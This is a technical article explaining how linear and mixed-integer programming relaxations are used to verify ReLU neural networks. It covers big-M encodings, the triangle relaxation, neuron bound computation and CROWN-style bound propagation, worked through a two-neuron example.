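# Linear programming relaxations for verifying ReLU networks, from single outputs to temporal properties

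## ReLU networks, the verification question and linear programs

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some, usually infinite, set. An early test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype consisting of 45 networks. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and any nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, among other properties, that a sufficiently distant intruder always produces "clear of conflict". No number of simulated flights could have proved this, although they could have made it more plausible.

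Such proofs are possible because the most common kind of network consists of linear pieces, and optimisation software handles linear problems best. The large number of pieces makes the proofs difficult.

### The network

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Number the layers 1 to L and write a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input. Layer k has a matrix of weights W⁽ᵏ⁾ and a vector of biases b⁽ᵏ⁾, which training sets and which stay constant afterwards. The layer first forms weighted sums of whatever the previous layer produced:

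z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each entry separately:

a⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each entry of z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the pre-activation of one neuron, and the matching entry of a⁽ᵏ⁾ is that neuron's output. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so the network's output is y = f(x) = z⁽ᴸ⁾.

A neuron with a positive pre-activation is active and passes the value on unchanged, so a = z. A neuron with a negative pre-activation is inactive, and a = 0. (At zero the two formulas agree.) Fixing the state of every neuron makes each layer linear, so the whole network is linear on the inputs that produce that pattern of states. The function f is therefore piecewise linear, and each piece occupies a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) trace the use of linear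 optimisation on trained networks to this fact. They also explain that inspecting the pieces one at a time is impractical because their number grows too quickly with the size of the network. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

### The verification question

The verification question is whether a network f maps every input in a region X to an output in a region Y. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) put this in the terms of software verification, where X is the precondition and Y the postcondition.

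Linear programming methods require both regions to be defined by linear inequalities, but this is only a mild restriction. For example, a network might read handwritten digits and give each of the ten digits a score. To ask whether small changes to one image of a 7 can alter the reading, we let X contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, which takes two inequalities per pixel. We let Y contain the outputs in which the score for 7 is at least as high as every other score, which takes nine more.

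Testing cannot settle the question, because a finite sample leaves gaps and a network can misbehave inside a gap. Three ReLUs are enough to show it. The function

s(x) = [ReLU(x − c + d) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − d)] / d

is zero everywhere except within distance d of the point c, where it rises to a spike of height 1. If the spike is a billionth wide and x ranges over [0, 1], a million random samples will miss it about 99.9% of the time. Nobody trains a network to contain such a spike, but trained networks do have abrupt changes of their own: Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which recolouring a single pixel turns the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. Deliberate attacks, which hunt for bad inputs instead of sampling blindly, find many such cases. When an attack finds nothing, though, the question stays open. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability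 in Simple Neural Networks*, make the same point about both testing and attacks: neither can guarantee the absence of errors.

Verification tools search for a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) falls outside Y. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. The tool combines constraints that describe the network, the constraints for X and the negation of the property, and a solver checks whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. The property holds exactly when none does. If Y has several inequalities, its negation is an "or" (the score for 0 exceeds the score for 7, or the score for 1 does, and so on), and a tool can check each alternative separately. The digit example needs nine searches, one for each digit other than 7.

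An equivalent and often more convenient way to check a property of the form y ≤ c is to find the largest value of y over X and compare it with c.

### Linear programs and whole-number variables

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function of real variables under linear constraints. It can be written as maximising c·v over all real vectors v with Av ≤ b, where an equation counts as two inequalities. If the constraints contradict one another, the program is infeasible. When a verifier's constraints describe a counterexample, infeasibility means that no counterexample exists. The simplex method, now nearly 80 years old, remains one of the most widely used ways of solving linear programs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

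A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Approach New Speed Limit for Seminal Problem* (2024) illustrates the usual reason for this requirement with a factory plan that calls for 500.7 couches. In verification, each whole-number variable is either 0 or 1 and indicates whether one neuron is active.

The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, so an LP can include them directly, but the ReLUs are not linear. If a neuron's state is known, its ReLU reduces to the linear constraints a = z and z ≥ 0 if the neuron is active, or a = 0 and z ≤ 0 if it is inactive. Fixing the state of every neuron therefore gives one LP. A MILP covers all combinations of states at once by leaving the states for the solver to determine.

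### Sound, complete, and what a relaxation can settle

A verification method is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Solving one LP for every pattern of neuron states is both sound and complete, but it is far too slow for most networks.

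The usual way to gain speed is to solve a relaxation, a problem with fewer or weaker constraints whose solutions include all those of the original. For example, allowing the 0-or-1 variables of a MILP to take any value in between leaves an ordinary LP. Every combination of values the network can produce still satisfies the constraints, but so do some that no input produces, such as one in which a neuron is in effect half active.

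The relaxed maximum can therefore prove a property but not disprove it. Suppose the property is y ≤ c. The maximum of y over the relaxation is at least as large as the true maximum, because the relaxation searches a larger set. If the relaxed maximum is no more than c, the property holds. If it exceeds c, the point that attains it may be one of the impossible combinations, so no conclusion can be drawn about the network, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang note of incomplete methods in this position.

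When the solver returns a solution that violates the property, running the real network on that solution's input values takes little computation. If the real output also violates the property, the property is false. This run refutes the property, while the relaxation only provides the input to test. Sampling has the opposite limitation, since it can refute a property but can never prove one over an infinite region.

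### How hard the exact question is

Theorists call LPs easy because the time to solve them grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, traces this guarantee to Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, whose number of arithmetic steps depends on the bit length of the data. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps does not depend on the bit length, as Kalai (2026) also reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

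Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the exact verification question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. In the verification question, "yes" means that a counterexample exists.

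The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate. They had not shown that, if a counterexample exists, there is one that can be written down in polynomial space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of every neuron as the certificate. Once these states are fixed, the problem becomes an LP, which can be solved in polynomial time. A standard theorem about LPs with rational coefficients also gives the missing bound on the length of the counterexample.

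The other half shows that the problem is hard by encoding a logic puzzle, 3SAT, as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) then equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is true and 0 if none is. For "not", x is replaced by 1 − x. The sum of these expressions over m clauses is m exactly when the choice satisfies every clause.

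The catch is that network inputs are real numbers. Three inputs of one third would satisfy a clause in which nothing is true, so the construction needs some way to force each input to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with ε small, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε passes this check, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 does. They substitute

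ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (By their account a longer version of the *Reluplex* article had already mended this half in another way, though not the first.)

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is limited, because the difficulty comes from the yes-or-no choice at each ReLU. A network with twelve ReLUs has at most 4,096 patterns and so needs at most 4,096 LPs, however many inputs it has.

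NP-completeness means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, but it does not determine how long a particular network will take to verify. The 300 ReLUs in the ACAS Xu experiments allowed about 10⁹⁰ activation patterns in principle, yet Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

### A two-neuron example

A network small enough to solve by hand is useful for comparing methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons with pre-activations

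z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

and its output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Kwiatkowska and Zhang start their own worked example with the same two neurons. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, meaning that each is active for some of the inputs and inactive for others. That leaves four cases, and in each of them y is linear.

| Neuron states | Where this happens | Output y | Largest y |
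|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| Only the first active | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| Only the second active | z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| Both inactive | z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2. Each row of the table is a small LP, and solving all four gives a complete verification. The property y ≤ 2.5 holds, and y ≤ 1.5 fails, with (1, 0) as a counterexample.

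A relaxation of this network will give a maximum of 2 or more, and the excess over 2 measures how loose the relaxation is. A relaxed maximum of 2.4 would prove that y ≤ 2.5, but one of 3 would leave this property undecided even though it is true.

### From one output to a sequence

Many networks run repeatedly. Schilling and Zimmermann describe the typical loop in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. A network N computes a control input from the state of a physical system, uₜ = N(xₜ₋₁), the system moves to a new state, xₜ = P(xₜ₋₁, uₜ), and the cycle repeats. The verification question is then whether the whole sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … behaves as required for every starting state x₀ in a given region.

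## Writing a ReLU network as linear constraints

Every step of that loop runs the same network, so the constraints for one run can later be repeated to describe a whole sequence. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so only a = max(0, z) still has to be encoded. For each neuron, this takes linear inequalities and one variable that is either 0 or 1.

### One neuron

Suppose we know two numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region X. Any valid pair works here, and the next section explains how to compute one. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and we can encode it with the single equation a = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, and the single equation is a = 0.

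An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u and needs more. Let δ be a variable that equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and require

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this form. The two lower bounds on a hold whether the neuron is active or inactive, since a ReLU's output is never negative and never less than its pre-activation. The value of δ determines which upper bound matters.

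| Inequality | With δ = 1 | With δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 | a ≥ 0 | a ≥ 0 |
| a ≥ z | a ≥ z | a ≥ z |
| a ≤ uδ | a ≤ u, which is true anyway | a ≤ 0 |
| a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) | a ≤ z | a ≤ z − l, which is true anyway |
| All four together | a = z and z ≥ 0 | a = 0 and z ≤ 0 |

When δ = 1, the constraints bound the output a above and below by z, so a = z, and a ≥ 0 then rules out negative z. When δ = 0, they bound a above and below by 0, so a = 0, and a ≥ z rules out positive z. Every z from l to u fits at least one of these cases, and z = 0 fits both, with a = 0 in each. So the constraints allow a pair (z, a) exactly when a = ReLU(z).

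Operations researchers call this a big-M formulation, after the large constant M that often replaces u and −l. The constant keeps an upper bound from having any effect when that bound should not apply. If the constant is too small, "a ≤ u" no longer holds automatically, and the constraints exclude things the network can do. Huchette and colleagues therefore require the interval [l, u] to contain the true range of z.

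### The whole network

To encode a network, a verifier collects four groups of constraints:

- the linear inequalities that define the input region X;
- the equation z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for each layer;
- the four inequalities for each unstable neuron, and a = z or a = 0 for each stable one;
- the negation of the property.

The result is a MILP that has a solution exactly when the network has a counterexample. The values of x in any solution are a counterexample.

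The negation of y ≤ c is y > c, but linear programs do not allow strict inequalities. A verifier can use y ≥ c instead, which is conservative because it also treats y = c as a violation, or it can drop this constraint, maximise y and compare the maximum with c.

When the negation is an "or", a single MILP can replace the nine separate searches of the digit example. Tjeng and colleagues do this by encoding the maximum of the rival digits' scores. Each rival gets its own binary variable, and exactly one of these variables equals 1, marking the highest-scoring rival. Before building the program, they discard any digit whose score provably cannot be the highest. On one of their digit classifiers, this eliminated between six and seven digits per image on average.

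For the two-neuron network from the previous section, with l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, the complete program is to maximise y = a₁ + a₂ subject to

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 2δ₁, a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − δ₁)

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ z₂, a₂ ≤ 2δ₂, a₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − δ₂)

with δ₁ and δ₂ each 0 or 1. The four choices of (δ₁, δ₂) reproduce the four rows of the earlier table of cases, and the maximum is 2.

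The encoding is compact. An ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unstable needs 300 binary variables and 1,200 inequalities, and the program is smaller when some neurons are stable. A digit classifier tested by Tjeng and colleagues has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only about 121 were unstable under small changes to a given image. That network was trained to be robust. A network of the same shape with different training had about 546 unstable ReLUs.

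### Where the encoding came from

The constraints were used before they were applied to neural networks. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) points to a 2014 study of sewers by Joseph-Duran and colleagues. Water overflows only once it exceeds some level, so the overflow, like the output of a ReLU, is the maximum of 0 and a linear expression.

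In 2017 several groups began using such constraints to verify networks. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used the same "sufficiently large" M for every neuron. (Their binary variable is reversed, with 1 meaning inactive.) They stated as a theorem that a network can map some input in a given set to an output in another given set if and only if the combined constraints have a solution.

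They call these constraints a "linear program" in their theorem and in much of their paper, but the constraints include binary variables, so they form a MILP. The difference matters because if the exact encoding were a true linear program, the theorem would prove that P = NP. Readers may find the same usage elsewhere in the early literature.

Lomuscio and Maganti tried the method on a controller for the classic task of balancing a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The network takes as input the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has three layers of 16 ReLUs and produces two scores, one for pushing the cart to the right with a force of 10 newtons and one for pushing it to the left. They searched for states in which pushing right was the sensible choice but its score did not exceed the score for pushing left by a required margin.

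With the pole leaning to the right and the cart near the middle, the commercial solver Gurobi found no state in which the controller pushed the wrong way. It also found none in a narrow range of states with the cart near the left end of the track. With a wider range of speeds and angles, it found one in under a second. The cart was near the left end and still moving left, and the pole was almost upright. Each of these queries covers a single decision by the controller, so they don't establish whether the pole stays up over many decisions in a row.

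The number of binary variables did not determine how long a query took in the experiments. One query about a controller for a two-link robot arm had 173 binary variables and took 3 seconds, while another about the same controller had 192 and took 47 seconds. A query about a news classifier had 526 binary variables and took 40 seconds.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave each neuron its own constant and correctly called the result a mixed-integer program. They used it to compute how much total change to an input a classifier can tolerate. Their version has six inequalities per neuron, two of which follow from the other four. They also warned that large constants give a weak relaxation.

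Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had no binary variables in his linear programs at all. A logic solver chose the states of the neurons, and an LP checked whether the choices made so far could be part of a counterexample. For neurons whose state was still open, the LP needed some linear description of the ReLU, and Ehlers used three inequalities:

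a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Tjeng and colleagues then replaced the single constant for each neuron with separate lower and upper bounds, l and u, as Fischetti and Jo had done. They noted in a footnote that relaxing their binary variable gives Ehlers's inequalities. Most other methods in this subject depend on this connection.

### Letting the binary take any value

Exact MILPs can be very slow. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, allowed 10,000 seconds per image for a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs. The full MILP verified 40% of the images and attacks had found counterexamples for some others, but about half remained undecided.

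The simplest remedy is to replace "δ is 0 or 1" with 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1, which leaves an ordinary LP. The variable δ then no longer has a definite meaning and can be eliminated. Liao and colleagues call the result folklore and give the following direct proof.

Fix a value of z between l and u. The lower bounds a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z do not involve δ, so they stay. Of the upper bounds, uδ rises as δ rises, while z − l(1 − δ) falls, because l is negative. The largest a that satisfies both is therefore found where they are equal:

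uδ = z − l(1 − δ), which gives δ = (z − l)/(u − l)

This fraction lies between 0 and 1 because z lies between l and u, so the relaxed program allows it. Substituting it into a ≤ uδ gives

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This choice of δ allows the largest a that any δ allows, and every smaller a that meets the lower bounds. The relaxed constraints therefore allow exactly the same pairs (z, a) as Ehlers's three inequalities. Each δ appears only in its own neuron's constraints, so eliminating the δ variables one neuron at a time does not change the maximum of the LP for the whole network.

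The three inequalities enclose a triangle in the (z, a) plane with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so most authors call them the triangle relaxation. Some call them the "Planet relaxation", after Ehlers's tool. All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so any convex region that contains the graph must contain the whole triangle. Therefore, no tighter convex relaxation exists for a single neuron described only by z and its bounds.

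The upper bound printed in the survey by Huchette and colleagues lacks the "− l" in the numerator. Without it, a would have to be negative whenever z is negative, which contradicts a ≥ 0.

### What the constant does

In the two-neuron network, with bounds of −2 and 2, the sloping side of each triangle is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

and the LP attains this value at x = (1, 0). There both pre-activations are 1, and the relaxation lets both neurons output 1.5, with δ = 0.75. The real network outputs 1 from each, for a total of 2.

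Now suppose M = 10 for every neuron, so that l = −10 and u = 10. These bounds are valid but looser than necessary. The sloping side becomes a ≤ z/2 + 5, and the same sum gives y ≤ x₁ + 10 ≤ 11. In general, the relaxed maximum for this network is M + 1 for any valid M, so it grows without limit as M increases.

| Constant M | Maximum of the exact program | Maximum of the relaxed program |
|---|---|---|
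| 0.5 (too small) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,001 |

Any valid M leaves the exact answer unchanged, because when δ is 0 or 1, M appears only in an inequality that has no effect. When δ is fractional, M affects both upper bounds, so the relaxed program's bound gets looser as M increases. The value in the top row, M = 0.5, is dangerous because both programs would "prove" that y ≤ 1.5, although the input (1, 0) gives 2.

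Separate values for l and u can also make the relaxation tighter than a single symmetric bound. If z ranges from −1 to 10, the triangle allows an output of up to 10/11, or about 0.9, at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Using −10 and 10 as the bounds instead raises this maximum to 5.

Solvers search for the exact answer by solving relaxed programs, so a bad constant slows down the exact program too. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on their classifier with 4,804 ReLUs by replacing each neuron's l and u with −M and M, where M was only the larger of −l and u. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images hit the time limit. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, which itself involves solving linear programs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the size of these constants as deciding whether such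 problems are tractable.

M is harmless to the exact program only in exact arithmetic. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a binary variable within 0.00001 of a whole number. *Integrality Focus*, a page from the manual of the optimisation package AIMMS, calls the consequence a "trickle flow". If M is a million, an inactive neuron with δ = 0.00001 may output 10. In the two-neuron network, a δ just below 1 could likewise let each output exceed z by 10, so the solver could return 22 as the exact maximum.

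A leak of this kind adds impossible behaviour and so causes false alarms, but rounding can also make a real counterexample appear infeasible. To guard against that, Lomuscio and Maganti let the equations between layers be off by tiny amounts. They had the solver minimise the sum of these amounts, which they capped at a millionth in most of their experiments.

### Reading the solver's answer

Apart from rounding errors, solving the exact program either proves or disproves the property unless the solver runs out of time. A complete method with a time limit can therefore end without an answer, as an incomplete method can.

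If the relaxed program is infeasible, the property is still proved, but whether it is infeasible can depend on the constant M. To check that y ≤ 3.5 in the two-neuron example, we add the constraint y ≥ 3.5. The LP is infeasible with M = 2, which proves the property, but feasible with M = 10, which leaves the property unproved even though it is true.

A solution to the relaxed program may not be a real counterexample, so its input must be checked on the original network. With M = 2, the relaxation allows the point x = (1, 0), y = 3. This point violates the property y ≤ 2.5, but the real network outputs 2 at this input, so the alarm is false. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the standard response, which is to refine the model and run the check again. The same point also violates y ≤ 1.5. The real output of 2 violates that property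 too, so the input is a genuine counterexample even though the network does not output 3 there.

If a = max(0, z) holds at every neuron in the LP solution, there is no need to run the network. The solution then describes real behaviour of the network, so it also solves the exact problem, without any binary variables. At the point above, a differs from max(0, z) by 0.5 at both neurons, and these two errors together account for the whole gap between 2 and 3.

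## Computing neuron bounds and solving the relaxation quickly

Every triangle needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its neuron's pre-activation. In the two-neuron network we could compute these directly, because both neurons take their inputs from the input box. A neuron in a later layer takes its inputs from other neurons, so its bounds depend on the ranges of their outputs. Verifiers therefore work forwards, using the first layer's bounds to construct its triangles, then using those triangles to bound the second layer, and so on. The network's output is also a weighted sum, so any method that bounds a pre-activation can bound the output too.

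Interval arithmetic, linear programming and linear bound propagation are the three common methods for computing neuron bounds. They give the same bounds for the first layer, where each pre-activation is a linear function of the input and its exact range over a box can be computed in one line of arithmetic. From the second layer onwards, they differ in how tight their bounds are and how much computation they need.

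### Interval arithmetic

Suppose every output of the previous layer lies between known limits, collected in the vectors p and q. A weighted sum is smallest when each output with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each output with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Write W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then

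l = W⁺p + W⁻q + b and u = W⁺q + W⁻p + b

If the input to a neuron's ReLU lies between l and u, its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), because a ReLU never decreases. These become the limits on the next layer's inputs. Computing the limits for every layer takes about as much work as running the network a few times.

In the two-neuron network, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4. The true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic adds the two neurons' maxima and ignores that both neurons receive the same input. The first outputs 2 only at x = (1, 1), and the second only at x = (1, −1).

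The error compounds from layer to layer. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) took a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, and let each input vary by up to 0.05 in either direction. The true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. Interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times too wide, while the triangle relaxation stayed close to the true range.

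### Two linear programs per neuron

To bound a neuron in layer k, a verifier can build the LP for all the earlier layers, with a triangle for each unstable neuron, and solve it twice, once to maximise the neuron's pre-activation and once to minimise it. These are the tightest bounds that the triangles allow. For the two-neuron network, the LPs give 0 ≤ y ≤ 3.

Computing bounds this way is slow because it requires so many LPs. A network with 10,000 neurons needs up to 20,000, and each LP for a later layer must encode all the earlier layers. The neurons within a layer don't depend on one another, so their LPs can run in parallel. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran them on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments used more than 22 CPU-years.

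The extra work does yield more proofs of robustness. On one of their digit classifiers, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, they allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. Using LPs throughout left 23% of the test images without a proof of robustness, compared with 33% for a low-compute version of the method described next.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation tracks how each quantity depends on the input, as an LP does, but needs only matrix multiplications. It computes an upper bound on a weighted sum of neuron outputs as follows.

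1. For each unstable neuron, choose one line above the ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle, a ≤ s(z − l) with s = u/(u − l). The lower line is a ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.
2. Look at the coefficient c of each output a in the sum. If c is positive, replace a with its upper line. If c is negative, replace a with its lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. For a stable neuron, use a = z or a = 0.
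3. The expression is now linear in the pre-activations. Replace each of these with the weighted sum that defines it, collect the terms, and go back to step 2 for the layer before.
4. At the input, the expression has the form c·x + d. Its maximum over the box takes the upper limit of every xᵢ with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of every other. For a box with centre x₀ that extends ε in each direction, the maximum is c·x₀ + ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) + d.

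The triangle has two lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Step 1 replaces them with a single line so that there is only one expression to carry backwards. Keeping both sides could double the number of expressions at every substitution.

In the two-neuron network both coefficients are positive, so only the upper lines matter. Substituting them gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which equals the LP's answer, and no solver was necessary. For a lower bound on y, the roles of the two lines swap and the slopes come into play:

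y ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ = (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂

The minimum over the box is −2 times the larger of the two slopes. Setting both slopes to 0 gives a bound of 0, which is exact, while setting both to 1 gives −2.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, called their version of this method CROWN. DeepPoly, which another group published soon afterwards, performs the same analysis. Both need a rule for choosing α, and the CROWN rule is to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

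½[αl² + (1 − α)u²]

which changes linearly with α, so the minimum is at one end: α = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On networks with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues could certify input changes 19% to 26% larger with their rule than with Fast-Lin.

However, minimising the area does not always give the tightest bounds. In the two-neuron network, l = −2 and u = 2, so every slope gives the same area, but the lower bound on y varies from 0 to −2 depending on the slope. The CROWN rule breaks the tie by choosing α = 1, which gives −2, a looser bound than the 0 from plain intervals. To avoid this, *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) computes both sets of bounds and keeps the tighter one for each neuron.

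Each layer's bounds require a separate backward pass. With n neurons per layer, a pass handles a whole layer at once by multiplying n × n matrices back through all the earlier layers, which takes on the order of n³ operations for each earlier layer. Over m layers, the total is on the order of m²n³. This is far more computation than intervals need, but it's polynomial and predictable. On a single CPU core, the 2018 program took about 3.6 seconds per image for a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 49 seconds for an image classifier with six layers of 2,048. Each time includes several rounds of bounding, because the program searched for the largest change it could certify.

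### Adding a second layer

The choice of method matters more once a network has a second hidden layer. Let the output of the two-neuron network feed one further neuron,

v = ReLU(y − 2.5)

Since y never exceeds 2, the pre-activation is never above −0.5, so v is always 0. A verifier with exact bounds would classify the neuron as inactive.

LPs for the first layer give 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, so the bounds on the new pre-activation are −2.5 and 0.5. The neuron now looks unstable. The sloping side of its triangle is

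v ≤ (0.5/3)(y − 2.5 + 2.5) = y/6

and with y ≤ 3, the relaxation allows v to reach 0.5.

Interval arithmetic gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4, so the bounds on the neuron's input are −2.5 and 1.5, and the sloping side becomes v ≤ (1.5/4)y = 0.375y. The first layer's triangles limit y to at most 3, so an LP solver that maximises v over the whole network still gets 1.125. The solver's answer is exact for this relaxation, but the interval bounds have made the relaxation looser.

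| Bounds on v's pre-activation | Method for v itself | Largest v |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: −2.5 to −0.5 | None needed | 0 |
| LP: −2.5 to 0.5 | LP or propagation | 0.5 |
| Intervals: −2.5 to 1.5 | LP or propagation | 1.125 |
| Intervals: −2.5 to 1.5 | Intervals | 1.5 |

The third row, with propagation, is a compromise that some tools offer as CROWN-IBP. It uses intervals for the hidden layers and a single backward pass for the output. Tang describes pure intervals, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN as settings of one algorithm that differ in how many layers back they trace each bound.

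### The backward pass as a solution to the dual

Propagation gave the same upper bound on y as the LP. Wong and Kolter found the reason in the LP's dual.

A standard way to prove an upper bound on y from linear constraints is to add the constraints together, weighted so that the intermediate variables cancel. Each inequality gets a weight of at least 0, and each equation can have a weight of either sign. The result is an inequality y ≤ c that every solution of the constraints satisfies. Finding the weights that minimize c is itself a linear program, called the dual. Any permitted weights give a valid bound, and the best ones give exactly the maximum of y in the original LP.

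A backward pass constructs such weights one layer at a time. Suppose the output a of an unstable neuron has coefficient c in the current expression. If c is positive, the pass gives weight c to the sloping side of the triangle. If c is negative, it splits the weight |c| between the two lower sides, with α|c| going to a ≥ z and (1 − α)|c| to a ≥ 0. Adding these two gives

ca ≤ cαz

which is the substitution from step 2. So the slope α records how the pass divides the weight between the two sides. Both shares must be at least 0, which is why α has to lie between 0 and 1, and every value in that range gives a sound bound. (One can also check this directly: αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.)

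Wong and Kolter showed that these weights obey almost the same equations as backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. They fixed every slope at u/(u − l), the value Fast-Lin uses, which gave them a bound from one backward pass without optimising anything. They could then train a network to improve this bound. A digit classifier trained this way provably misclassified at most 5.82% of test images under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel.

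If l and u come from the same relaxation of the earlier layers, backward propagation with the best slopes reaches the LP's value exactly. The backward pass never gives weight to both the sloping upper side and a lower side of the same triangle, but this doesn't loosen the bound. Adding the upper side to a ≥ 0 with equal weights only gives z ≥ l, and adding it to a ≥ z only gives z ≤ u. The earlier layers already imply both inequalities. The match can fail when a verifier imposes tighter limits on a neuron than the relaxation implies, as it does when it splits a problem into cases.

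### Optimising the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this fact in an algorithm now known as α-CROWN. The algorithm starts from the CROWN slopes. At each iteration, it computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to every α, takes a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and clips each slope to [0, 1]. In the two-neuron example, moving both slopes from 1 to 0 raises the lower bound on y from −2 to 0, the LP's value.

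Gradient descent may not find the best slopes, so α-CROWN approaches the LP value but may not reach it. Stopping early still gives a sound bound, because the slopes at every step are valid. Xu and colleagues report that the procedure can be 10 to 100 times faster on a GPU than solving an LP.

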